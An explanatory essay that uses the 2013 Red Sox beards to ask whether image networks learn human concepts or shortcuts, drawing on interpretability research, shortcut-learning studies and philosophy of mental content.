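# Do a Deep Network's Concepts Match Human Concepts? The Example of Recognising the Boston Red Sox

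## The Red Sox example and how an image network learns a label

A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. "Deep" refers to the number of layers of computation between input and output, not to depth of understanding (Bryn Mawr College lecture slides, 2025). One common use of these networks is image classification, in which the network takes a photograph and produces a label, meaning a word or phrase from a fixed list. People sort photographs too, using concepts, the mental representations with which they group things and reason about them. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, a short reference page from a research group that studies the future of AI, lists as an open question whether a network that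 produces the same labels as people has also formed the same groupings.

Suppose somebody trains a network on many thousands of labelled sports photographs, then gives it a new baseball photograph, and it correctly outputs "Boston Red Sox". We can't tell from the correct label alone which cue produced it. A cue is any property of an image that carries information about the label. The photograph might contain a cap, a beard, a stadium wall and a particular shade of evening light, and the network could have used any of them.

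### Four explanations for one correct label

Most people would say they recognise the Red Sox by the logo and the uniform. Networks can learn such features too. *Brand > Logo* (2018), a study of a network that names fashion brands, examined which images most strongly activated individual units, the small computing elements that make up a network. It found units that responded to the Adidas logo and one that responded only to the Harley-Davidson logo. But other units that mattered for Adidas responded to vertical or horizontal stripes, so the network didn't rely on the logo alone, even though it could detect it.

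The network might instead have used beards to predict the label. If beards appear more often in the training photographs of the Red Sox than in those of other teams, a beard is evidence for the label, and a network can use it without representing anything like a team.

Or the network might have a concept of the team, meaning that it represents the Red Sox as an organisation that plays against other organisations, hires and trades players, and remains the same club when it changes its shirts. People disagree about how much of this a system would need to represent to have a concept.

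The remaining possibility is a pattern that people have no word for. *Learning Person Trajectory Representations for Team Activity Analysis* (2017) describes a real case from basketball, in which a network tells professional teams apart by movement alone, with no logo or uniform in the data. When the researchers pooled all of a team's possessions in a game, the model usually named the right team. It did worst on the Phoenix Suns, at around 65%, still far above chance. Some of the patterns it learned from the path of the ball look like a "Z" or an "S" when plotted, others like an "M" or a "W", and coaches have no names for them. But some of the possessions that the model most confidently assigned to the Boston Celtics showed the pick-and-pop, a stock Celtics play, so part of what the network used does have a name, at least among people who follow basketball.

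Concepts we have no word for also vary in how easily we can learn them. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk on translating between human and machine vocabularies, the researcher Been Kim uses the Korean word *jeong*, an affection stronger than liking and weaker than love, never romantic, which only grows with time. English has no equivalent, but an English speaker can learn the idea with enough background. Some machine categories look harder to teach. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, an AI safety researcher, mentions an image classifier that seemed to have a detector for "lemon tennis balls". Shah argues that a network trained on a narrow range of data can use many features that people ignore, because those features are little use for anything else people do.

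These explanations can all be partly true. A network could add a little evidence from beards to a lot of evidence from caps, or the other way round.

The Red Sox case is an illustration, not a reported experiment, but people were discussing the worry behind it during the season in question. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (Open Philanthropy, 2014) transcribes a discussion from October 2013 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that if builders cannot look inside a system, they can say only that it recognised the last thousand cats, and they will miss failures that an inside view would have revealed. Yudkowsky also described a hypothetical bank whose network is not allowed to use race but turns down black applicants because it can use something correlated with race, and said that more or less this had since happened. Dario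 Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, doubted that opaque perception of this kind would necessarily make an AI dangerous. The group then argued over which categories are natural, meaning that any good predictor has reason to form them.

### Beards in Boston and New York

Facial hair was a pretty good cue for recognising the Red Sox in 2013. The outfielder Jonny Gomes turned up scruffy at spring training, and teammates joined in. By the start of the World Series that October, The Day's *Band of bearded brothers leads Red Sox to Series* described Boston's dugout as "overflowing with facial hair". The Week's *The Boston Red Sox beards* reports that most of the team grew beards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Red Sox beards to be shaved at Gillette headquarters* reports that all of them did, but *World Series is Boston Strong*, in the student newspaper The Weekly Ringer, names a prominent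 exception, Koji Uehara, the pitcher who finished the team's games.

The cue spread beyond the players. The club offered one-dollar tickets to bearded fans for a game on 18 September (Schoch, 2018, *Red Sox Sell $1 Tickets to Bearded Fans*). Before the first game of the World Series, even the statues outside the ballpark had beards (NBC Connecticut, 2013, *Beards Flowing for Game 1 of World Series*). A photograph of the crowd could therefore include the cue without showing any players.

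The players then shaved off their beards. David Ortiz and Shane Victorino arranged to shave at a razor company's headquarters just after the team won the title, and by January Gomes was promising to "start 2014 pretty clean", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Red Sox beards?* reported. A network that relied on beards in the 2013 photographs would have had trouble with the next season's. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and later data a distribution shift. A cue like the beards is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct, and it fails when conditions change.

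The New York Yankees, Boston's traditional rivals, provide the contrast because they banned beards for about half a century. *Yanks amend longstanding facial hair policy, to allow 'well-groomed beards'* (2025) traces the ban to opening day in 1973. George Steinbrenner, the new owner, disliked the players' hair but did not yet recognise them by their faces, so he wrote down their uniform numbers and had the manager order haircuts. The player manual later forbade all facial hair except moustaches, with a religious exemption. CBS News' *New York Yankees drop beard ban after 49 years* dates the rule from 1976 instead. Whichever date is right, the ban was not always followed, and the catcher Thurman Munson has a full beard on his 1976 baseball card. On 21 February 2025 Steinbrenner's son Hal relaxed the policy to allow "well-groomed beards".

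The Yankees are useful here because their ban on beards tied a player's facial hair to his employer. The pitcher Gerrit Cole had his beard shaved off at a New York hotel before the press conference that introduced him as a Yankee. Michigan Public's *A brief history of beards and baseball* (2025) prints two photographs of him taken about two months apart, one as a Houston Astro and one as a new Yankee. Dayton Daily News' *New York Yankees drop ban on beards* noted that Clay Holmes and Gleyber Torres left the Yankees and arrived at their next spring training with beards. A classifier that had to separate Boston's 2013 players from New York's could have identified many of them by whether they had a beard.

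It would have worked less well against the rest of the league, where players could mostly grow whatever facial hair they liked. The timing of a photograph also matters. Four days before the ban ended, the Yankees left notes on the players' chairs telling them to arrive clean-shaven for photo day the next morning, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Training a network on the official portraits from that session would have taught it a pattern that the club stopped requiring the same week.

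So the beards were a strong cue for one season and one pair of teams. Whether a network would learn this cue depends on how training works.

### What training rewards

A photograph reaches a network as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the picture is in colour. In a small teaching example by Glassner, a network sorts images of single digits, each 28 pixels by 28, so the input is 784 numbers. These go to a layer of 50 units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. Ten output units then weight and add the 50 activations in the same way, which gives ten scores, one per digit. The network has 39,760 adjustable weights and constants.

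A network for photographs follows the same plan with more layers and far more weights. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* explains that later layers build on earlier ones to extract increasingly abstract features. OpenAI researchers, quoted by AI Impacts, traced how one network assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

For baseball, the thirty major-league teams replace the ten digits. A standard formula turns the thirty scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all thirty. The weights start out random because, if they all started at zero, every unit in a layer would receive the same correction and the units would never come to differ (Brown University slides, 2020). With random weights, the network initially gives the correct team a probability of roughly one in thirty, about the same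 as guessing.

In each training step, the network assigns probabilities to the possible labels for a picture, and the training procedure compares them with the label a person chose. The error, or loss, is usually −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss falls from about 3.4 at *p* = 1/30 to about 0.1 at *p* = 0.9. The procedure uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with the next picture.

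The arithmetic at the last layer shows how little the label specifies. Take a picture labelled "Boston Red Sox" and a unit with activation *a*. The correction to the weight that connects this unit to the Red Sox score is proportional to

(1 − *p*) × *a*

and nothing in that expression depends on what the unit responds to. If one unit responds to beards and another to the letter on the cap, and both are active, both weights go up. On a picture of some other team, the weights from active units to the Red Sox score come down again, in proportion to *p* × *a*, where *p* is now the probability that the network wrongly gave to the Red Sox. A unit that responds to grass therefore tends to lose on the other teams' pictures what it gained on Boston's. A unit keeps its influence if it helps to separate Boston from the other teams in the training set, and that is the only test it has to pass. Being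 the *right* kind of evidence earns it nothing extra.

David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, makes the same point using the example of cats and dogs in an interview by Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. He says that finding the tips of the ears might be enough to tell the two apart, since cats' ears are pointed and dogs' tend not to be. The way people happen to photograph objects can also provide such cues. Notes on a talk by a computer-vision researcher, *Antonio Torralba on machine vision, human vision*, record that nearly all mugs in online images have the handle on the right. A network trained on those images has no way to learn that this position is optional.

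An engineer who wants a system to use a particular cue has to build that in. The sports system in *Towards Comprehensive Basketball Understanding* (2026), for example, is designed to use jerseys and faces. For each player, it takes eight moments from the video, crops the picture to the player, and passes the crops to a model with an instruction to read the colour and number of the jersey. A separate tool compares faces with a gallery of official headshots and returns a name only when the match is close enough. A classifier that learns from labels alone is trained without any instruction about which cues to use.

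### Classifiers and vision-language models

For a classifier of this kind, "Boston Red Sox" is a position in a list of outputs. Renaming it "class 17" would change neither the training nor the final weights. Only the pictures connect the label to a city, to a sport with rules, or to a rival in New York.

A vision-language model learns from images and text together and can describe a picture or answer questions about it. The text supplies facts that no photograph shows. In an example from *REAL* (2025), a language model answered "Boston Red Sox" without a picture when asked about a baseball team in Boston, Massachusetts, notable for raising awareness of the nerve disease ALS. A model that combines such knowledge with vision is a much better candidate for having a concept of the team than a classifier with thirty outputs.

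Training with text can also affect the visual categories a network learns. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) examined CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and found that "nfl team merchandise" was a good description of what one unit responded to. The description held up when the researchers tested it against similar categories, such as tennis merchandise. A person would recognise this category, but it includes helmets, jerseys and scarves from a whole league, so it is closer to the logo-and-uniform explanation than to a concept of any one team.

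A vision-language model could have read a team's entire history and still identify the team in a photograph by the players' beards. One test item in *MuCRASP* (2026), a paper on making vision-language models smaller, concerns the likely mascot of a team in a baseball photograph. The reference solution is that the mascot is a bear, because an advertisement on the outfield wall for "workbears.com" contains the word "bears". The smaller model gave the same answer with the same reasoning. An advertiser's web address is much weaker evidence of a team's mascot than a cap would be, but the answer counts as correct.

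## What having the concept of a team would require

Finding a team's mascot in an advertiser's web address doesn't show that a model has a concept of the team. The evidence needed to show that depends on what having a concept requires, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about this. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, warns that a rich enough definition would exclude networks before anyone had examined one. At least four standards are in use, and a network can meet some but not others.

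### Four standards

The least demanding standard for having the concept of a team is picking out the right images. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, starts from the undemanding view that concepts are abilities and don't require consciousness. Räz separates a concept's extension, everything it applies to, from its meaning, which includes inferences such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Labelled pictures supply only part of an extension, and a network that sorts the 2013 photographs correctly can pick out that part, whichever cue it uses.

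A stricter standard requires the network to keep recognising the team when conditions change. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a child learning addition, who has learned it if she can solve new, moderately difficult sums. Learning comes in degrees, so she may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. A similar test for the Red Sox would use photographs from 2014, after the players had shaved. A network that relied on the letter on the cap would do much better on these than one that relied on beards, but it might have learned a more durable cue rather than the concept of a team.

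Many theorists also require a concept to support inferences. Boge discusses Alex, a parrot that was asked what was the same or different about pairs of objects, some in colours new to the tests. The philosophers Newen and Bartels concluded from cases like this that nobody can have just one concept. They think that to have the concept of a colour, an animal needs the concepts of a contrasting colour and of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours.

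Someone with the concept of the Red Sox can infer that the team plays its home games at Fenway Park, that it can't play against itself, and that it would still be the Red Sox if every player left and the club redesigned the uniform. *Concepts* (Shea, 2024) describes a related requirement, the generality constraint: anyone with the concepts to think that Anji loves Bryce can also think that Bryce loves Anji. Likewise, anyone who can think that Boston beat New York can think that New York beat Boston. A classifier with thirty outputs, one for each team, has no output for beating, so we have no reason to credit it with either thought. A vision-language model can at least produce both sentences and answer questions about them.

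The remaining standard requires a causal or historical relation to the team. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, but it is a picture of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Similarly, if another club copied Boston's uniforms and beards exactly, a photograph of its players would not be a photograph of the Red Sox, even if no network could distinguish it from one.

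The philosopher Saul Kripke similarly held that a name refers to something through a chain of uses that leads back to it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) extends this account to AI systems. The label "Red Sox" easily meets this standard, because the person who labelled the training pictures took the name from other people, who took it from the club. But the label would meet it just as easily in a network that used only beards, so we learn very little from it about what happens inside the network.

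### Why a team is harder than a dog

Dogs share a biology that makes them look like dogs. People rely on this kind of causal link when they think about animals. Shea reports that children say a skunk is still a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat, because they assume that some hidden property makes it what it is and normally produces its appearance. A network that recognises dogs by their snouts, fur and ears is therefore using effects of the biology that makes them dogs.

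A baseball team's owners choose its uniform and can replace it, and the Red Sox players chose to grow their beards. Somebody is a Red Sox player because he has a contract and a place on the roster, neither of which a camera can record. Gerrit Cole's face stayed the same when he moved from the Astros to the Yankees, but the correct team label changed.

Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, distinguishes concepts by what makes them right or wrong: the reality that experts investigate, the social and linguistic world, or a person's own experience. Social concepts can keep their identity through small, continuous changes, as a person does. Rugby is still rugby even though the authorities regularly change its rules, but people needed the concept of a new game when a pupil at Rugby School picked up the ball and ran with it. A club can likewise replace its whole roster gradually and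 remain the same club. To keep track of the Red Sox through these changes, a system has to group people who never met and may look nothing alike, based on the institution that connects them.

Labelling pictures by team may well be easier than labelling them by breed of dog, since teams print their names on their shirts. But a network can label the pictures very well without representing any of the facts that make the labels correct.

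### "Red Sox", or "Red Sox or bearded player"?

Suppose some internal state of a network, such as a pattern of activations, occurs when the network receives a picture of a Red Sox player, and also when it receives a picture of a bearded stranger in a plain shirt. We could say that the state means "Red Sox player" and the network has made a mistake about the stranger, or that it means "Red Sox player or bearded person" and the network has made no mistake.

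The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in the 1980s as the disjunction problem. It arises for the simplest causal theory of meaning, on which a state represents whatever causes it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. On this theory, your "cat" state represents crumpled paper as well as cats, so you haven't made a mistake.

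Fred Dretske, another philosopher, reached the problem through the idea of indication. One event indicates another if, given the first, the second is certain under the local conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If squirrels start ringing them too, the ringing stops indicating a visitor, rather than indicating one falsely. Representations can be false, so Dretske needed more than indication to explain them.

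Some researchers call any internal state a representation if it correlates with something. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that correlation alone gives no basis for calling a state mistaken and no clear answer about what it represents. If correlation were enough, green leaves would represent past sunlight. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that showing that two networks organise their inputs alike doesn't settle what either one represents.

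People gave the network's output label, "Red Sox", its meaning, just as they did with "%", so the label is wrong on a picture of a stranger. Nobody assigned a meaning to the network's internal state, and the proposed answers disagree about what it means.

One proposal is that a mental state means whatever causes it under normal conditions, so a state can mean "dog" even if someone sometimes mistakes a fox for a dog in fog. For a network, the obvious candidate for normal conditions is the training data. But if those data contain only Boston and New York in 2013, beards and Boston go together there too, and the proposal doesn't settle which of them the network's state means. Fodor also asked why a state that, in good light, only dogs cause should mean "dog" and not "dog in good light".

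**Functions.** Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, among others, hold that a state represents what it has the function of responding to. On many such theories, these functions come from natural selection, and a state can be wrong in the way a heart can malfunction. Networks didn't evolve, so they resemble Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a person, created by accident in a lightning strike and without any history. Landau and Keren favour Shea's response that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but could acquire it as he learned from feedback. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report a similar argument by Mollo and Millière that training is itself a form of selection and so gives a network's states functions.

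That would make error possible, but it leaves open which function the beard state has. Biologists' examples are ambiguous in the same way: a rabbit that freezes at anything resembling a dog survives as well as one that freezes only at dogs. Millikan replies that dogs explain why freezing helped, because dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes don't. Applied to the classifier, this reasoning favours "Red Sox", because responding to a beard lowered the loss only when the man in the picture belonged to the team. A critic could answer that the beard alone explains the lower loss. The state's function could also have been to predict what the labeller would write.

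Dretske suggested in 1981 that a state gets its meaning during a learning period, while a teacher makes sure that it responds to the right things. Later responses to other things then count as errors. Fodor objected that children have no clear moment when learning ends. This objection is weaker for a classifier, because its engineers can stop training and freeze the weights.

His other objection does apply to the network. If the bearded stranger had appeared just before training ended, he would have triggered the state then, so perhaps the network had learned "Red Sox or bearded player" all along. We can rule this out by pointing to what the labeller intended. That answer is good enough for engineering, but it can't explain where meaning comes from, because it starts with somebody else's intentions.

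Dretske later added a requirement, after considering ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets guide them down to the low-oxygen mud they need, but if a bar magnet is held above them, they swim up and die. We could describe this as the magnets misrepresenting where the mud is, or as the magnets correctly indicating the local magnetic field. Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, so that its state can't just stand for a fixed list of cues. A classifier that learns to use beards, caps and a stadium wall and then stops learning has such a list. A system that could go on to use radio commentary, a fixture list or next year's uniform would come closer to meeting the requirement. The philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that an animal's list of cues also becomes fixed when the animal dies.

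**Asymmetric dependence.** Fodor's answer was that foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes didn't. This gives a clear result for a network that relies only on beards. If the Red Sox shaved, they would no longer trigger the state, but bearded strangers still would. If the network stopped responding to beards, neither group would trigger it. The connection to the team depends on the connection to beards, and not the other way round, so the state means something like "bearded man".

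For Fodor, it does not matter that the network learned about beards from pictures of Boston, because he required the dependence to hold at a single time. Without that requirement, his theory would wrongly treat the salivation of Pavlov's dogs as a thought about food, since the bell makes them salivate only because food did. If the network responds to beards, caps and walls separately, there is no single connection on which all the others depend, and the theory may assign the state no meaning. That looks like a fault in the theory, since people also recognise dogs in several separate ways.

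*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a state's meaning from its causal role in a simpler computation that the network approximately carries out. If a network nearly implements a procedure for checking whether two things are the same, but treats one mismatched pair as a match, it is natural to call that a misrepresentation. Similarly, labelling the stranger as Red Sox would count as an error if the best simple description of the network were "find the team, then give the label", but not if it were "find the beard, then give the label". Researchers can investigate which description fits better by changing the network's internal states and observing its output, though the answer would still be debatable if the network partly fit both.

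Philosophers have not reached general agreement on an answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of causal theories. Anyone who says that a network "thinks the stranger is a Red Sox player" is therefore assuming one of the disputed answers, probably without noticing.

### People use incidental cues too

A television viewer changing channels in October 2013 could have recognised the Red Sox by their beards. Nobody would conclude from this that she had no concept of the team, so it seems unfair to conclude that a network has no such concept because it also uses beards.

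The usual reply is that how someone recognises a thing differs from what makes it that thing. Shea reserves "concept" for a representation that refers to something, and uses "conception" for the information a person draws on to recognise it and reason about it. In a well-known example from Tyler Burge, someone believes that arthritis can occur in muscles. The belief is false because the person's concept still refers to a disease of the joints. On the same view, as Hampton describes it, someone who thinks snakes are slimy has the right concept and a wrong belief. The viewer's beard rule is part of her conception of the Red Sox, but the roster determines who is on the team.

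This defence of the viewer also applies partly to the network. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite an AI that, in their words, learned the label "wolf" to mean the snow in the background of pictures of wolves. On Shea's distinction, that conclusion is premature, because the network may have used snow to recognise wolves without its internal state referring to snow.

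But something other than the snow has to connect the state to wolves. The viewer has many other connections to the Red Sox. She can read the shirts, she has heard of Fenway Park, and she would take back what she said if she learned that the bearded man wasn't on the team. A classifier that uses only beards is connected to the team only by the beards and the label that people attached. So reliance on beards doesn't prove that a network lacks the concept, but the comparison with people works only if the network also has some of their other connections to the team.

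### Human concepts, proxies and names

Under Freiesleben's testable definition, part of a network represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept, and if removing or altering that part changes the concept's role in the prediction. A concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. "Bearded ballplayer" qualifies, so a network could learn a human concept that is wrong for the label.

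Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Engineers often reuse parts of a trained network for a new task with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its first dataset. But noise too faint for people to see can change a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon", so the network must use some features that people don't. Freiesleben speculates that useful concepts that people don't use probably outnumber those they do.

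He is much more sceptical that networks store human concepts in single units. Studies have matched as many as 37 units in one network to "airplane", and removing such units usually did little damage. If he is right, a network could represent the Red Sox across many units, and failing to find a single "Red Sox unit" would be only weak evidence that it lacks the concept.

Räz raises a different problem with the airplane example. The network had learned to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars, and researchers matched one of its units to the airplanes in the pictures. But the part of a picture that shows an airplane also shows a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the unit might respond to that instead. Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that if a speaker of an unknown language points at a rabbit and says "gavagai", nothing the speaker does can establish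 whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part".

The method also chose its names from a fixed list, so if the list had "cap" and "uniform" but not "beard", a beard unit would get the wrong name or none. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends separating two uses of "feature", one for the internal state and one for what the state stands for. The measurements identify a state, and a person then supplies the name "airplane". Räz still thinks there is evidence that networks learn real relations between concepts, and recommends checking any name with several independent methods.

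Boge thinks the word "concept" is too strong and proposes "functional concept proxy" instead. This is something inside a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks but not in some tasks outside that set. A beard-based state fits this definition well if it sorts the 2013 photographs but fails on the 2014 ones, or doesn't help answer a question about Fenway Park.

Boge's main evidence comes from a network that generates images. When researchers switched off units associated with trees, trees disappeared from its pictures, as we would expect if the units worked like a concept of trees. But other units in such networks produced flaws, such as greyish-violet smudges in bedrooms. Because people don't connect beds with smudges, Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between pixels and had no concept of a bed. This argument isn't decisive, because a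 network that makes a strange extra connection may still have the sensible ones. Boge's more general doubt is that training towards one fixed objective gives a network little chance to add new connections to a concept, as a student does when gradually learning more about a word from the first lecture. He accepts that systems with several kinds of input could make the case for real concepts much stronger.

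A network that relies on beards resembles Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Boge worries more about the reverse, which he calls the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, where a network succeeds by using features that hold up well on new data but that people have no concept for. In one experiment, a network learned to predict a pendulum's motion from its past positions, and two of its internal values matched the spring and damping constants that physicists use. The researchers could recognise the match because they already knew the physics. In a field without established concepts, they wouldn't know what to compare the values with. The same problem arises on a small scale in basketball, where coaches have no names for some of the ball paths that helped a network tell teams apart.

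Beckmann and Queloz are more willing than Boge to compare what networks learn with concepts. Their best example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older language model from Anthropic. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and its strongest activations occurred only for that bridge. When researchers forced its activation far above the normal range, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz call this a functional analogue of conceptual understanding. A similar feature for the Red Sox would be much better evidence of a team concept than a beard detector. But a bridge stays in one place and keeps its shape, so the example leaves out most of what makes the concept of a team difficult. Boge's test would be whether the network also used the feature in tasks about trades, rosters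 and a change of uniform.

Much of the disagreement between Freiesleben and Boge comes from their definitions. Freiesleben asks what a part of the network responds to and how it contributes to the prediction, while Boge also requires connections to other meaningful representations. The same state could therefore count as a learned concept for Freiesleben but a proxy for Boge. Freiesleben's dispute with Räz is smaller than it appears. He presents Räz as finding compelling evidence for concepts in individual units, but Räz writes that concepts are not, or not only, in individual neurons and have distributed representations. Freiesleben would change his mind if he saw a network whose individual units respond to human concepts and whose predictions lose those concepts when somebody removes the units.

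## Why training can favour beards over the logo

Whether a state that tracks beards counts as a concept or a proxy matters only if training would produce such a state. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −log(*p*) averaged over all the photographs, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This average is lowest if, for every combination of cues, the probability the network gives to "Red Sox" equals the share of Red Sox pictures among those with that combination.

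Using another cue, whether it is a beard or a logo, can never raise this minimum, and lowers it whenever the cue carries information about the label that the other cues don't.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose half the photographs show Red Sox players and half show players from other teams. The Red Sox logo is readable in 50% of the Red Sox photographs and in 1% of the others, perhaps on a fan's cap in the background. A beard appears in 80% of the Red Sox photographs and 30% of the others. Within each group the cues are independent, so a bearded Red Sox player is as likely as a shaven one to have a readable logo.

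A network that answers "Red Sox" only when it finds a logo is right on 50% of the Red Sox photographs and 99% of the others, which averages 74.5%. A network that uses only beards is right on 80% and 70% respectively, which averages 75%, so the beard is a slightly more accurate cue than the logo.

The best predictor uses both:

| Logo readable | Beard | Share of Red Sox photographs | Share of other photographs | Probability of Red Sox |
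|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 0.3% | 0.99 |
| Yes | No | 10% | 0.7% | 0.93 |
| No | Yes | 40% | 29.7% | 0.57 |
| No | No | 10% | 69.3% | 0.13 |

Each probability is the Red Sox share divided by the sum of the two shares in its row. The beard hardly matters when a logo is readable, but it decides the answer when there is no logo. The predictor's answer is "Red Sox" in the first three rows, which is correct for 90% of the Red Sox photographs and 69.3% of the others, or about 79.7% overall. Its average loss is 0.41, compared with 0.50 for the best predictor that uses only the logo and 0.69 for tossing a coin. Training therefore pushes the network towards using the beard as well.

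Suppose the team now shaves, so only 10% of the Red Sox photographs show a beard, and nobody retrains the network. It still recognises the half of the Red Sox photographs with readable logos, but only a tenth of the rest. Its accuracy on Red Sox photographs drops to 55% and its overall accuracy to about 62.2%, while the logo rule's accuracy stays at 74.5%. The average loss of the combined predictor rises to 0.69, about the same as always giving each answer a 50% probability, because it now gives the wrong answer a high probability for many clean-shaven players. A network that used only beards would be right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

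The combined predictor's use of beards in 2013 does not seem to have been a mistake. The beard was a good cue then, and ignoring it would have lowered accuracy by five percentage points. It became a bad cue later, when the players shaved.

Engineers normally test a network on photographs they held back from training. If those photographs come from the same season as the training set, the combined predictor scores 79.7% and the logo rule 74.5%, so an engineer who goes by the score will choose the one that does worse the following year. A larger test set from 2013 would only make the engineer more confident in that choice.

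### What makes a cue a shortcut

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" for whole decision rules as well as for single cues. Many rules fit the training data. Some of them also work on new data drawn in the same way, and shortcuts are the ones in this group that stop working when the data change. A standard test can eliminate a rule that works only on the training pictures, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from the rule the engineer intended.

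They demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern. When the researchers put the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions. It could also have done well on the first test by using the shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network was able to learn positions because it had a separate weight for every pixel position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

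Animals can also solve a task using a cue that the experimenters didn't intend. Geirhos and colleagues pass on a story about rats that navigated a maze by the smell of its paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

On this account, whether a rule is a shortcut depends partly on what people want the network to do. If an archivist only needs to sort the 2013 photographs, the beard rule works, and it seems unfair to call it a shortcut. The same rule is a shortcut if someone expects the network to recognise the Red Sox in general. Researchers have measured many real cases of shortcuts, such as networks that recognise cows by the grass around them.

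### How easily the network can extract a cue

Some cues are easier for a network to learn than others, and learning an easy cue can keep the network from learning a better one. Real training therefore often fails to find the best predictor, although the worked example assumes that it does.

Researchers call the preference for easy patterns simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which they could measure a feature's simplicity exactly, by counting the thresholds needed to separate the classes. The simplest feature needs one threshold, because positive numbers belong to one class and negative numbers to the other. In a more complex feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four thresholds. Every feature predicted the label perfectly by itself. To find out which features a trained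 network used, they shuffled one feature at a time among the examples, which breaks its connection with the label.

Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features did not affect accuracy, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The networks could learn the complex features, and did so once the researchers removed the simple one.

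The same thing happened with pictures. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above each photograph of a vehicle, always a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using the digit alone, and swapping the vehicles did not change their answers. Yet one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles.

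In their most striking result, the networks relied on a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy, although each of the complex features could give 100%. The networks got about 95%, and a search over training settings didn't help. Combining several networks, a common way to improve accuracy, didn't make them use the complex features either. The cross-entropy objective alone can't explain this, because a network that used the complex features would have had a lower loss. But the data were built to make the difference in simplicity extreme, and it is hard to say how many thresholds are needed to detect a beard or a logo.

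In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They generated examples from two hidden numbers, a core feature that gave the correct class 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They spread both across an input of 100 numbers and scaled up the shortcut's contribution to make it more available. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would partly rely on the shortcut, so they measured how much more the network relied on it than the ideal classifier did.

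When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive, as with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64-fold in the input. Adding layers made this bias worse. Networks without nonlinear units (here, units that output zero below a threshold) showed relatively little of it.

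For pictures, Hermann and colleagues treated the area an object covers as a form of availability. Each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class, and an 18-layer image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the class less well. In more natural pictures of birds, the network likewise depended on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour reduced this dependence.

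In a theoretical analysis of an idealised, very wide network with one nonlinear layer, the network depends more on the feature with the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the feature's strength in the input and *μ* measures how far apart it puts the two classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.04. The network therefore depends more on the less reliable feature once that feature is about 24% stronger. The derivation uses several approximations, and the bias first appears in the ninth derivative of the quantity analysed, so I would take the result as evidence for the direction of the bias but not its size.

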